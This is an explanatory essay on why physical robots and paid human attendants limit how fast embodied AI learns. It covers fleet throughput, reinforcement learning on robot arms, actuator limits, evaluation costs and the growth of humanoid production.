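# Robots and paid human feedback as limits on how fast embodied AI can learn

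## Why copies of a program learn in parallel and robots do not

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm or a humanoid. Its recent progress owes much to the method behind chatbots, in which engineers train a large model on examples until it produces the right output. For a chatbot, that output is the next piece of text, and for a robot it is the next movement. People had already written the text from which chatbots learn, and a program that needs more practice can often get it inside a computer. Robots, however, practise by moving in real time. Somebody has to build each one, and a person is usually nearby to show it the task, tidy up after it or judge the result. How fast embodied AI can improve therefore depends in large part on the supply of these machines and people.

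### How copies of a model share what they learn

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and it learns by changing them. For each example, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's error on that example. A thousand computers can each hold an identical copy of the model and work through different examples. Each sends its gradient to a central server, which averages the gradients, updates the parameters and sends the new values back. Every copy then benefits from all the examples, though it has processed only a thousandth of them. By contrast, a thousand human apprentices who spend a day on different jobs each gain one day's experience, plus whatever they can tell one another.

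In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) quantified this advantage for a hypothetical language model of the year 2030. He credits the underlying argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Steinhardt argued that how fast the model's copies could learn together would depend on how many copies there are, how quickly each acquires data, and whether training can use all that data in parallel.

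The number of copies that can usefully learn in parallel depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples whose gradients the server averages before it changes the parameters. In a small batch the average is mostly noise, so doubling the batch roughly doubles the progress that each update makes. Beyond the critical batch size, the average already points in almost exactly the right direction, and extra examples add almost nothing. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives a way to predict the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. It was in the tens of thousands of examples for image recognition and in the millions for a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing tens of thousands of games at once. The paper's theory also implies that harder tasks have larger critical batch sizes. Steinhardt therefore expected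 little loss from spreading the learning over very many copies.

Steinhardt estimated in two ways that about a million copies of a model could feasibly run at once, each learning at human speed. The first estimate is based on hardware, since a developer that has trained a model still has the computers it used. Steinhardt projected that the computation needed to train a 2030 model would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a middle range of 0.4 to 10 million. If the training run lasts no more than 1.2 years, those computers can run about 1.5 million copies at once. The second estimate is based on demand. ChatGPT had 13 million daily active users in January 2023, and Steinhardt guessed that it produced about 50,000 person-days of text for them each day. Twenty times that usage would be a million person-days. A million copies would together gain a million days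 of experience each day, which he rounded to 2,500 years.

All this was a forecast of what would be feasible, and it has two weaknesses. The hardware route counts the compute needed to run the copies but not the compute needed to turn their experience into updates, which is at least twice as large under Steinhardt's assumptions about training. Years of experience also measure exposure rather than learning, and a model may learn less from a year than a person does. Even a tenth of the forecast figure, however, would be 250 years of experience a day.

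### What a body changes

A robot's policy is the model that turns what the robot senses into movements. Like any other model, it is a list of parameters and is just as easy to copy. In *SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, a fleet of robots uploads each finished attempt at a task, along with any human corrections, to a central learner, which sends revised parameters back to every robot. The parameters take seconds to tens of seconds to arrive. Adding robots reduced the time needed to reach a given level of performance almost in proportion to their number, so robots can also learn in parallel from shared data, at least in fleets of this size.

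A chatbot's developer can gather experience in parallel by running more copies of the program on more chips, but doing the same with robots requires more machines, each with a place to stand, objects to handle and, often, a paid person to attend to it. A robot also takes an hour to gather an hour of experience, and nobody can speed this up much. By contrast, Steinhardt's median guess was that a 2030 language model would think at five times human speed, and that its developer could raise this to 125 times by accepting a fivefold loss in total output.

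*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a working day on which 96 robots practised packing phones into boxes, all feeding their experience into a single shared policy. They ran for a combined 660 hours, or 27.5 days, compared with the million days in Steinhardt's forecast. Matching the forecast in the same working hours would take about 3.5 million robots. The comparison is rough because it sets a recorded figure against a projection for 2030, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

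Steinhardt noted that physical data costs much more to collect than digital data, and that evolution has adapted people well to physical work, which makes human performance harder for machines to match. He expected AI to master actuators, the geared motors that move a robot's joints, later than digital tools, and was unsure whether it would do so by 2030. He gave a 40 per cent chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own.

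### Two arms and a towel

Teaching a robot to fold a towel shows what physical experience consists of and who provides it. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL-100* with a pair of robot arms. An actuator drives each joint, and a gripper at the end of each arm holds the cloth. The policy receives 1,024 points that trace the shapes in front of the robot, along with the positions of the joints and grippers, and outputs a short series of target positions for both arms.

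Training began with demonstrations. A person steered the arms remotely (teleoperation) while the system recorded what the arms sensed and how they moved. The operator recorded 400 attempts, called episodes, in 5 hours. The policy then learned to imitate the operator by making the same movements in response to the same sensor readings. With imitation alone, it folded the towel in 34 of 50 tests.

Handling a towel is hard to learn by imitation. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026), which used a cheaper arm, reports two typical failures. Sometimes the gripper cannot get under an edge that lies flat on the table. Other times the cloth slips and wrinkles into a shape that the demonstrations hardly covered, and the robot hesitates or stops.

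Trial and error can fill such gaps. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself controls the robot, and the training software makes movements that led to success more likely. Lei and colleagues collected 896 attempts, known as rollouts, over 11 hours and improved the policy between rounds, which raised success to 47 of 50. They then collected another 654 rollouts over 8.5 hours, updating the policy soon after new attempts came in, and success reached 50 of 50. A faster version of the policy then folded the towel in all 250 attempts.

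A person watched and pressed a key when the towel was properly folded, which scored the episode as one; the rest counted as zero. The key press is about the simplest form of human feedback, which is a person's judgement of a system's behaviour, used as a training signal. A reward model, which is trained on many such judgements, can take over some of the scoring. Each new episode also needs a reset, in which someone or something lays the towel out again. Lei and colleagues call resets a practical bottleneck that they have yet to remove.

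The three stages add up to 1,950 episodes in 24.5 hours. An episode took about 45 seconds at every stage, so no matter how well the policy learned to fold, it gathered experience no faster than the human operator had.

Learning to fold that towel took robot-hours and paid human-hours, both of which are scarce. A person had to watch each attempt and press the key, so the human-hours rose along with the robot-hours, even during the 19.5 hours of trial and error that Lei and colleagues describe as autonomous. That description is right about steering, which a person did for only a fifth of the total. All these hours went into one task with one kind of towel. The finished policy folded a towel of an unfamiliar shape in 80 per cent of tests without retraining, but a towel of a different material took another one to three hours of training.

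Better models may need far less practice. *RoboICL* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to control a robot after giving it at most three demonstrations as part of its input. Across three tasks, including towel folding, the average progress score was 63 out of 100 with one demonstration and 79 with three. With none, 11 of 15 attempts earned no credit. But the scores reward partial progress and rest on five attempts per task. After three demonstrations, three of the five attempts to fit a peg into a hole stalled at the point of insertion. General knowledge can evidently replace many demonstrations, since the model used at most three instead of 400. These results don't show whether it can also replace the 1,550 rollouts that took the towel policy from usually working to always working in tests.

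### Waiting and paying

A shortage of hours can hold learning back through either speed or cost. The limit is speed when some steps have to follow others and no amount of money can shorten them. If more hours can be bought right away, the limit is cost.

McCandlish and colleagues found a simple formula for the exchange between the two. Let *S* be the number of successive updates that a training run needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and *E* the number of examples it uses up. Let *S*min and *E*min be the smallest possible value of each. Then, approximately,

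(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1

The number of updates, *S*, determines how long training takes, and the number of examples, *E*, determines how much it costs. The critical batch size is *E*min divided by *S*min, and a run with batches of that size takes twice the minimum of both. A developer who wants to finish in 1.1 times the minimum number of updates has to use 11 times the minimum number of examples. That can be worthwhile if an example takes very little computing time, but it rarely will be if each one takes 45 seconds of two robot arms and a person's attention. McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on images, text and games, so for robots it shows the general form of the trade-off but gives no usable numbers.

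Nearly all of the 24.5 hours of towel folding reflected a limit on cost, because more robots could have done the work in parallel. Twenty pairs of arms, each with an attendant, could have gathered the same 1,950 episodes in about an hour and a quarter. The total robot-hours and human-hours would have stayed the same, but someone would have had to buy the extra arms. A smaller part of the time could not have been avoided by adding arms, because the policy improved in rounds, each round needed new attempts by the latest version, and each fold would still have taken just as long.

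Spending more money does not always buy more hours of robot operation right away, however, because factories have to build the robots and employers have to find and train the operators. For a whole industry, a limit on cost can therefore become a limit on speed. On the day when the 96 robots packed phones, the entire fleet stood idle from noon until one because the operators, who scored the attempts, reset the scenes and watched for accidents, were at lunch. Paying a second shift of operators would have kept the robots running, but adding a 97th robot would have meant waiting for a factory to build it if nobody had one in stock.

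## How much experience a fleet of robots can gather

The amount of training data that a fleet produces in a day is the product of five numbers:

useful hours per day = robots × 24 × share of the day running × share of running time spent on the task × share of data kept

A robot counts as running when it is switched on, staffed and available for practice. It spends part of that time waiting for resets or recovering from faults, and only its attempts at the task yield data. Engineers then discard some recordings, for example because a sensor failed or the robot moved in ways the policy shouldn't copy.

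The 96 robots that practised packing phones provide realistic values. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, they ran from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour off for lunch, which is 29 per cent of a day. On average, 65 of the robots (68 per cent) were carrying out the task at any moment. The policy copied movements only from successful attempts. Since it succeeded in 79 per cent of tests before this training and 98 per cent afterwards, the share of data kept was probably around 90 per cent. Checking only for faulty recordings removes much less. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, ran automatic checks on 10,208 hours of existing data from robots and simulators and excluded only 135 hours. Raw recordings probably contain more faults, because developers tend to drop their worst data before publishing.

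With the phone packers' values, 100 robots would gather about 426 useful hours a day, out of a theoretical maximum of 2,400. Changing one factor at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Useful hours per day |
|---|---|
| None | 426 |
| 200 robots instead of 100 | 852 |
| Running 58% of the day (a second shift) | 852 |
| Running 90% of the day | 1,322 |
| 90% of running time spent on the task | 564 |
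| 12.5% of running time spent on the task | 78 |
| 99% of data kept | 469 |
| 50% of data kept | 237 |

Doubling any factor doubles the experience gathered, but none of the three shares can exceed 100 per cent. Even if all three reached that limit, the fleet would gather only 5.6 times as much as before, and any further increase would require more robots.

The figure of 12.5 per cent comes from an experiment in which Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for robots, trained a robot to plug in a network cable. The company's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that two hours of training yielded just 15 minutes of robot data, and that resets and other overhead took up the rest.

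A second formula shows why overhead can matter so much:

episodes per robot-hour = 3,600 / (task seconds + reset seconds)

Here, reset seconds include all the time between one attempt and the next. Faster arms help most with long tasks, and faster resets help most with short ones. In phone packing, the median attempt lasted 192 seconds in a cycle of about 246 seconds, which gives 14.6 attempts an hour. Halving the attempt time would raise this to 24, but halving the reset time would raise it only to 16.4. For the network cable, the company reports a range of attempts for its experiments. If the two hours contained 400 attempts, the low end of that range, each attempt took about 2 seconds in an 18-second cycle. Halving the attempt time would then raise the rate from 200 an hour to 213, while halving the reset time would raise it to 356.

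### What slows a robot down

A robot's speed depends first on its actuators. An electric motor spins fast but exerts little torque, or turning force, so robots use gears to trade speed for torque. With a gear ratio of 100, the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed with a hundred times its torque, minus losses to friction in the gears. Making a joint both stronger and faster requires a more powerful motor, which adds weight that other joints have to carry.

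Moving faster also takes disproportionately more torque. If a robot follows the same path *k* times as fast, its joint accelerations rise by a factor of *k*², and so does the torque needed to produce them. The torque that holds the arm up against gravity stays the same. Suppose a shoulder joint needs 10 newton-metres to hold the arm and another 5 to accelerate it. At double speed it needs 10 + 20 = 30 newton-metres instead of 15. Torque is roughly proportional to the current in the motor, and heat to the square of the current, so the motor heats up about four times as fast while it accelerates. The motor can withstand this briefly, but a robot that overheats has to slow down or stop, and so loses some of the time it saved within each episode.

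Gears limit precision as well. Their teeth never fit perfectly, and the resulting slack, called backlash, lets a joint turn slightly while the motor stands still. A tenth of a degree of slack in a joint 60 centimetres from the gripper moves the gripper by about a millimetre. Friction adds to the error because a joint may stick and then jump. These errors are serious for a task such as driving a small screw. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Physical Intelligence's post, points out that this task requires sub-millimetre alignment. The tip of the screwdriver is 10 centimetres from the grip, so any rotation of the gripper shifts the tip further.

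A robot also reacts with a delay, because its camera images must reach a computer that calculates the next movements and sends them back. In the phone-packing fleet, the computers were in the cloud, and most operations on the channel that returned movements took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any waiting. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 4 to 5 centimetres in that time. To avoid constant pauses, developers have the policy plan a short series of movements, known as an action chunk. Physical Intelligence's underlying model plans one second ahead, and the robot typically carries out the first 0.4 seconds before it plans again from a new image. If a cloth slips before then, the robot continues with the planned movements, and at double speed it travels twice as far before it can correct itself.

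The need for safe contact also limits how fast a robot can gather experience. A moving arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a collision at double the speed releases four times as much energy into the arm, the object or an operator's hand. A robot near people or fragile objects therefore has to move more slowly than its motors allow.

Making a robot move faster also partly changes the task, because the objects around it do not speed up too. A dropped towel still falls at the same rate. In one task from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots put flowers in a vase. The flexible stems swing more when the arm moves faster, so the robot has to wait for them to settle or learn a movement that cancels the swing. A gripper holds an object by friction, and a sudden acceleration can pull the object out of a grip that was secure at half the speed. Demonstrations at normal speed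 contain few examples of such events, so the faster version needs its own data.

Robots can also save time by changing their technique. When Physical Intelligence's robot first learned to plug in the network cable, it often approached the port, backed off, adjusted its position and tried again. After practice, it kept the connector pressed against the port and wiggled it until it slid in, a technique no demonstration had shown. The median attempt time fell from 4.6 seconds to 1.3, compared with 2.9 seconds for human operators steering the robot.

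The phone-packing fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its running time to faults. Its 96 robots had 30 faults, of which 19 began in the computers or the network and nine in hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors. But there was one fault for every 22 robot-hours, so a robot running day and night would break down about once a day.

The loss stayed small because the software let the other robots keep working when one had a fault. In a replay of the day's records, stopping the whole fleet for ten minutes after every fault reduced the number of episodes by 26 per cent. Making every robot finish an attempt before each policy update reduced it by 67 per cent, because the other robots had to wait for the slowest one.

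Robots show little wear in a single day. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Google that ran for months. The grippers' fingers wore down unevenly, so robots that had started out alike ended up with differently shaped hands.

### Fleets from 2016 to 2026

To study how robots could learn to pick up objects, Levine and colleagues collected about 800,000 grasps in two months, using between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time. Each arm had its own bin of household and office items. It checked whether a grasp had succeeded by measuring whether its fingers had closed completely, and by comparing pictures of the bin before and after it dropped whatever it was holding. Dropping the object also returned it to the bin for the next attempt. People only had to switch the system on and swap the objects from time to time.

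Google researchers used the same approach two years later in *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018). Seven arms collected 580,000 grasps over four months, about 800 robot-hours in total. The researchers changed the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends.

Grasping from a bin is unusual because the scene is ready for another attempt whether the last one succeeded or failed. Later projects took on tasks without this advantage. Ye and colleagues describe a shift from scripted grasping towards datasets in which people steer the robots through a wider range of tasks and places.

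| Experiment | Robots | Period | Episodes | Episodes per robot per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 6–14 | 2 months | 800,000 | 950–2,200 |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 7 | 4 months | 580,000 | 690 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 96 | 1 working day | 9,834 | 102 |

The last column averages over calendar days for the two Google experiments, so it includes any days when the arms stood idle. Tasks have also become longer, so lower figures in that column don't necessarily mean that robots have become less productive. Kalashnikov and colleagues' totals imply a grasp every five seconds, whereas packing a phone usually takes around three minutes. The newer fleet gathered 660 robot-hours in one day, close to what the seven arms accumulated in four months. That is nearly seven hours a day per robot, compared with about one for the seven arms.

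Each episode in these experiments produces a single result, success or failure, so the number of episodes matters as well as the number of hours. A robot that grasps objects gets hundreds of results an hour, while a robot that packs phones gets about 15. If phone packing needed as many episodes as Kalashnikov and colleagues collected for grasping, the 96 robots would have to work for 59 days.

### Why trial and error is expensive on a robot

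An episode of phone packing contains about 3,500 recorded time steps but earns only one score. To learn from it by reinforcement, the training software has to work out which movements deserved the credit. Many systems use a second model for this, called a critic. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the score to expect if the robot makes movement *a* in situation *s* and acts well from then on. The software adjusts the critic until, as nearly as possible,

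*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is any reward the robot receives immediately, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the movements *a*′ it could make next. The factor γ is slightly below one, so earlier success counts for more. When an attempt succeeds, the final movement receives a high estimate. Further updates pass that estimate back to the movement before it, and eventually to the start of the episode.

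Kalashnikov and colleagues chose the arms' movements with a critic of this kind. It scored 64 random candidates, then another 64 that resembled the best six, and the arm made the movement with the highest score. The critic can learn from attempts made by any version of the policy, so old data stays useful. The team made up to 15 million updates from its stock of grasps. A program that learns a video game can discard its games after each update and play new ones, since a computer can generate them easily. Kalashnikov and colleagues judged this impractical for robots, which would have had to grasp a wide range of objects again after every update.

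Training on old data alone worked less well, however. When the system was trained only on the existing 580,000 grasps, it picked up unfamiliar objects in 87 per cent of tests. Adding 28,000 grasps that the arms collected during training raised this to 96 per cent. The new grasps increased the data by less than 5 per cent but removed more than two thirds of the failures, probably because they exposed mistakes that the current policy was making.

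Without such improvements in method, adding data improves performance slowly. Levine and colleagues trained their system on roughly an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of their data. In tests of 120 grasps each, the failure rate fell from 47.5 per cent to 36.7, 25.0 and then 17.5. Each doubling eliminated 23 to 32 per cent of failures. At the average pace, reaching a 1 per cent failure rate would have taken eight to nine more doublings, or more than 40 years with the same fleet. That estimate may be optimistic, because the later grasps came from a better policy and were probably more informative.

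Kalashnikov and colleagues retrained the older method on all of its original data, and it succeeded in 78 per cent of their tests, compared with 87 per cent for their own method before the additional grasps. A more sample-efficient algorithm, which improves a policy more per attempt, can therefore replace a good deal of robot time. Software developers can often compensate for an inefficient algorithm with more computing, but on a robot every extra attempt adds time and wear.

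Robots also need some early successes to learn by trial and error, because a policy that always fails earns a reward of zero on every attempt and has nothing to learn from. The grasping arms could begin with random or loosely scripted movements, which succeeded in about 10 to 30 per cent of attempts. Random movements will almost never drive a screw, so robots usually learn harder tasks from demonstrations before they practise alone.

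### The RL token

Physical Intelligence's March 2026 method combines a large pretrained model with a small one that learns quickly. The large one is a vision-language-action model, a policy that outputs robot movements and is built on a model pretrained on images and text. It has billions of parameters, and Xu and colleagues thought retraining it would take too much time and data to do within a few hours of practice. The large model could already pick up a screwdriver, but it often failed in the last millimetre, when the tip had to meet the screw.

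For each task, Xu and colleagues first collected between 1 and 10 hours of demonstrations and adapted the large model to them. They also trained a network to compress the model's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. To make the token retain most of the information, they trained a second network to reconstruct the full description from it. After this stage, they kept the large model fixed.

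The robot then practised with two small networks, a critic and an actor. The actor receives the token, the positions of the robot's joints or gripper, and the movements that the large model proposes, and it outputs a revised version. Training pushes it towards movements that the critic rates highly but penalises it for straying far from the proposal. In symbols, it minimises

−*Q*(*x*, *a*) + β‖*a* − *ã*‖²

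where *x* is the actor's information about the scene, *a* the revised movements, *ã* the proposal and β the strength of the penalty. An actor under this penalty could easily end up copying the proposal, so the training software hides the proposal from it in some of the examples. Each output covers a fifth of a second, or ten control steps. This leaves far fewer decisions to assign credit to than if the actor chose every step separately.

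The robot practised each of four tasks for 400 to 1,000 episodes, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task. Its success rate at driving a screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent, and it completed the hardest phase of some tasks up to three times as fast. Each part of the design contributed. In the network cable task, replacing the token with a standard image-recognition network halved the number of successful insertions per minute, and removing the penalty reduced it by more than half.

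The few hours of practice exclude resets, the demonstrations for each task and the original training of the large model. Xu and colleagues note that models of this type learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Most of the practice covered only the critical phase of a task, which typically lasts 5 to 20 seconds. A person still had to score every attempt and decide when the small networks should take over. The method does show that a robot with broad prior training can fix a specific weakness with very little additional experience.

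*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later extended this from single tasks to a general policy, trained on eight tasks with 16 two-armed robots. The tasks included restocking groceries and making tea, cocktails and fruit juice, and each drink typically took three to five minutes. After practice that typically lasted a few hours and included occasional human corrections, the policy succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts on average. One of the system's models predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of a single expected score, because an average can hide a movement that rarely works but does very well when it does.

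In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* compared the RL token with a method that pools successful attempts from a fleet of robots. On a task that involved plugging in a phone charger, the RL token reached 75.8 per cent and the fleet method 97.5 per cent. Across five tasks, the RL token averaged 12.3 percentage points lower. But the RL token used one robot and the fleet method used between 16 and 96, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method learns more from an hour of robot practice.

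More robots clearly helped the fleet method. When each robot practised for the same time, 16 robots brought phone packing to 86.7 per cent and 96 robots to 98.3 per cent. Training with only eight robots left the policy worse than before, possibly because they supplied too few successful examples for the situations where it failed. The larger fleets provided both more hours and more variety, and we cannot tell from the experiment which mattered more.

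### Robot time for testing

Developers also need robot time to find out whether a new policy is better than the old one. Small differences between good policies are expensive to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates of two policies, the number of trials that each policy needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between equally good policies to 5 per cent. The value 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 95 and 99 per cent, this gives

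*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0099) / 0.04² ≈ 281

Testing both policies takes about 560 trials. At 4.1 minutes per cycle, phone packing would require 38 robot-hours, or nearly three working days for two robots. Confirming an improvement takes longer as robots become more reliable. For the next fivefold reduction in failures, which would raise the success rate from 99 to 99.8 per cent, it would take roughly 1,460 trials per policy and 200 robot-hours in total.

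Published tests are usually smaller. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each policy 120 times, split between two robots not used in training. The best phone-packing policy succeeded 118 times, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 94 to 99.5 per cent. That is enough to show that it improved on its starting rate of 79 per cent, but 120 trials are too few to distinguish a 95 per cent policy from a 99 per cent one. Even the towel-folding policy that succeeded in all 250 attempts could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.2 per cent.

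Large improvements and short tasks take much less robot time to test. Fifteen trials per policy are enough to distinguish success rates of 20 and 65 per cent, so the 50 that Xu and colleagues used in their main tests were more than enough for the screw task. Kalashnikov and colleagues tested their final policy on 714 grasps, which would have taken about one robot-hour at the average pace of their data collection.

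Comparing versions of a training method multiplies the robot time needed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes six altered versions of its method for phone packing, which adds up to 720 trials and about 49 robot-hours at the fleet's usual pace. Even then, some of the differences were too small to interpret. For example, updating the robots' policy every 500 training steps led to 86.7 per cent success and updating it every 1,500 steps led to 80.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

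A fleet can save some of this time, because the attempts that people score for training also show how often the policy succeeds. These scores are an imperfect measure, though, because the policy keeps changing during training, and because robots of the same model differ slightly, so a policy may do better on the robots it trained on than on others. All 96 robots could run the 560 trials in under half an hour. A laboratory with two robots would need nearly three days before it could test its next idea.

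## How fast the number of robots can grow

More robots would shorten that wait, but makers have to build and sell them. Makers were on course to ship at least 50,000 humanoids in 2026. A humanoid has a human-like body, though it may roll on wheels instead of walking. How fast output can grow from there depends on demand and the supply of a few precise mechanical parts, most of which go into the joints.

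### What goes into a robot

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of a humanoid's parts at $30,000 to $150,000. Actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of this, sensors for 10 to 20, computers for 10 to 15, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10 each. The actuators' share depends on what other equipment the robot has. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) puts it at more than 30 per cent for a humanoid with five-fingered hands and expensive chips and sensors, and more than 50 per cent for some basic models without such hands.

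Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* gives an industry range of 28 to 44 per robot. A two-armed research robot of the kind that learned to fold towels would have 16 if each arm had seven joints and each gripper had one motor. If half of McKinsey's parts bill pays for about 30 actuators, one costs roughly $500 to $2,500, and 16 cost $8,000 to $40,000. Actuators probably make up more than half of the research robot's parts bill, because a robot that stands at a table and plugs into the wall needs little else apart from cameras, a frame and a computer.

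The motor in an actuator turns because current in its copper coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets. The strongest magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and let a small motor produce a large torque. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and drive electronics adjust the current, often about a thousand times a second, to bring the joint to its target.

Between the motor and the joint sits a gear or a screw. Robot arms often use a strain-wave gear, also known as a harmonic drive. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup, which bends to the plug's shape. Teeth on the outside of the cup mesh with a rigid ring at the two ends of the oval. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, so the gear ratio is

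200 / (202 − 200) = 100

Many teeth mesh at once, which leaves almost no backlash. But the cup has to flex millions of times without cracking, and small errors in the teeth would spoil the fit, so these gears are slow and expensive to make.

Legs carry more weight, so designers often drive them with planetary roller screws. In these screws, threaded rollers between a nut and a shaft convert the motor's rotation into a strong straight-line push. A research robot without legs does not need these screws, which are among the scarcest parts in the industry.

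### Why hands are the hardest part

Optimus has nearly twice as many actuators in its hands as in the rest of its body. The motors in the hands have to be small, which makes them weak. Some designers place the motors further up the arm and pull the fingers with cable tendons, which can stretch and fray. A hand also needs a sense of touch. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by another consultancy, estimates that matching human touch would take more than 100 sensors per hand. McKinsey finds no standard design for touch sensors, many of which come from start-ups. It also notes that six-axis force sensors need careful calibration, which manufacturers have hardly automated.

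Hands also wear out quickly because they take the force of nearly every contact with an object. According to Roland Berger, advanced hands last less than a year in high-volume use. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the hands were still the hardest part of Optimus to design in October 2026. A robot with simple grippers avoids most of these problems but gathers no experience of using fingers.

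### How many robots there are

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). The firm's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives less than half that number for all of 2025. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, more than 97 per cent of them from Chinese makers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

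The counts differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that AgiBot ranks first if wheeled models count, and that its competitor Unitree argues they should not. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, counted only about 7,000 sales in 2025. According to its press release, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), that figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial uses beyond research and entertainment. Yet the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that research institutions and companies collecting training data had bought many of them, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026).

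Zhu Kai, who runs a large training centre for humanoids in Beijing, gave a figure of 23,000 for China alone in the first half of 2026 (The Standard, 2026). This is more than either worldwide count, so he probably used a broader definition. He said fewer than 5 per cent of these robots could do practical work on a production line, which would be fewer than 1,150. Zhu blamed a shortage of good training data, but his centre produces such data, so he has an interest in that explanation. The low number is plausible, because although Counterpoint assigns 13 per cent of shipments, or nearly 3,000 robots, to manufacturing, the firm still described factory and warehouse deployments in the third quarter as proofs of concept.

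About a third of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, and 27 per cent, or some 5,900, went into research and data production. If each of those 5,900 matched the phone-packing robots, which averaged 4.3 useful hours a day, together they would gather about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years, of experience each working day. The true figure is probably lower, because many research robots stand idle for much of the week. By comparison, Steinhardt forecast that the copies of a language model would gather 2,500 years of experience a day.

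Humanoids remain a tiny part of the robot population. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports a stock of 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Humanoid shipments are growing much faster than this mature industry, from a much smaller base, but forecasters expect that growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global predicts shipments of about 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of 70 per cent a year after a year in which shipments roughly tripled.

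Some makers have announced far more robots than they have delivered. Tesla started its high-volume Optimus line in Fremont, California, in October 2026 but had not disclosed how many robots it had built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The company intends the line to make a million robots a year. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports a company target of 20,000 a week for the end of 2027, about as many as all makers shipped in the first half of 2026. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that reaching this rate would probably take at least a year and that parts of the design were still changing, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026).

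Figure AI, another Californian company, says it can build one robot an hour and has a goal of 12,000 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even if the factory never stopped, one robot an hour would give 8,760 a year, which is short of that goal. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, raised its 2026 target for its industrial model to 5,000 after delivering about 1,000 humanoids of all types in the first half of the year. AgiBot has the strongest production record. It says it had built 20,000 robots in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Counterpoint credits it with shipping 9,700 in the first half of that year.

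### Parts that limit expansion

The supply of parts is a bigger obstacle to expansion than factory space. Tesla cleared an old car line in 46 days to make room for Optimus, but a single company's target of a million robots a year would require 28 million actuators for the robots' bodies alone. That is almost eight times as many as in all the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, which numbered 600,000 and contained about 3.6 million actuators if each had six joints.

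Ordinary motors, battery cells, cameras and power electronics should be relatively easy to obtain, because makers of electric cars and consumer devices already use them in huge numbers. McKinsey sees the greatest risk in strain-wave gears, roller screws, force and touch sensors, and magnets. Making the gears requires special tools and measuring equipment, and robot makers take a long time to approve a new supplier. Roller screws have few suppliers and long delivery times. Humanoid.guide (2026), which sells market reports, puts the Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems at 50 per cent of the market for strain-wave gears and China at 42 per cent, and says Chinese producers have a cost advantage of 30 to 70 per cent.

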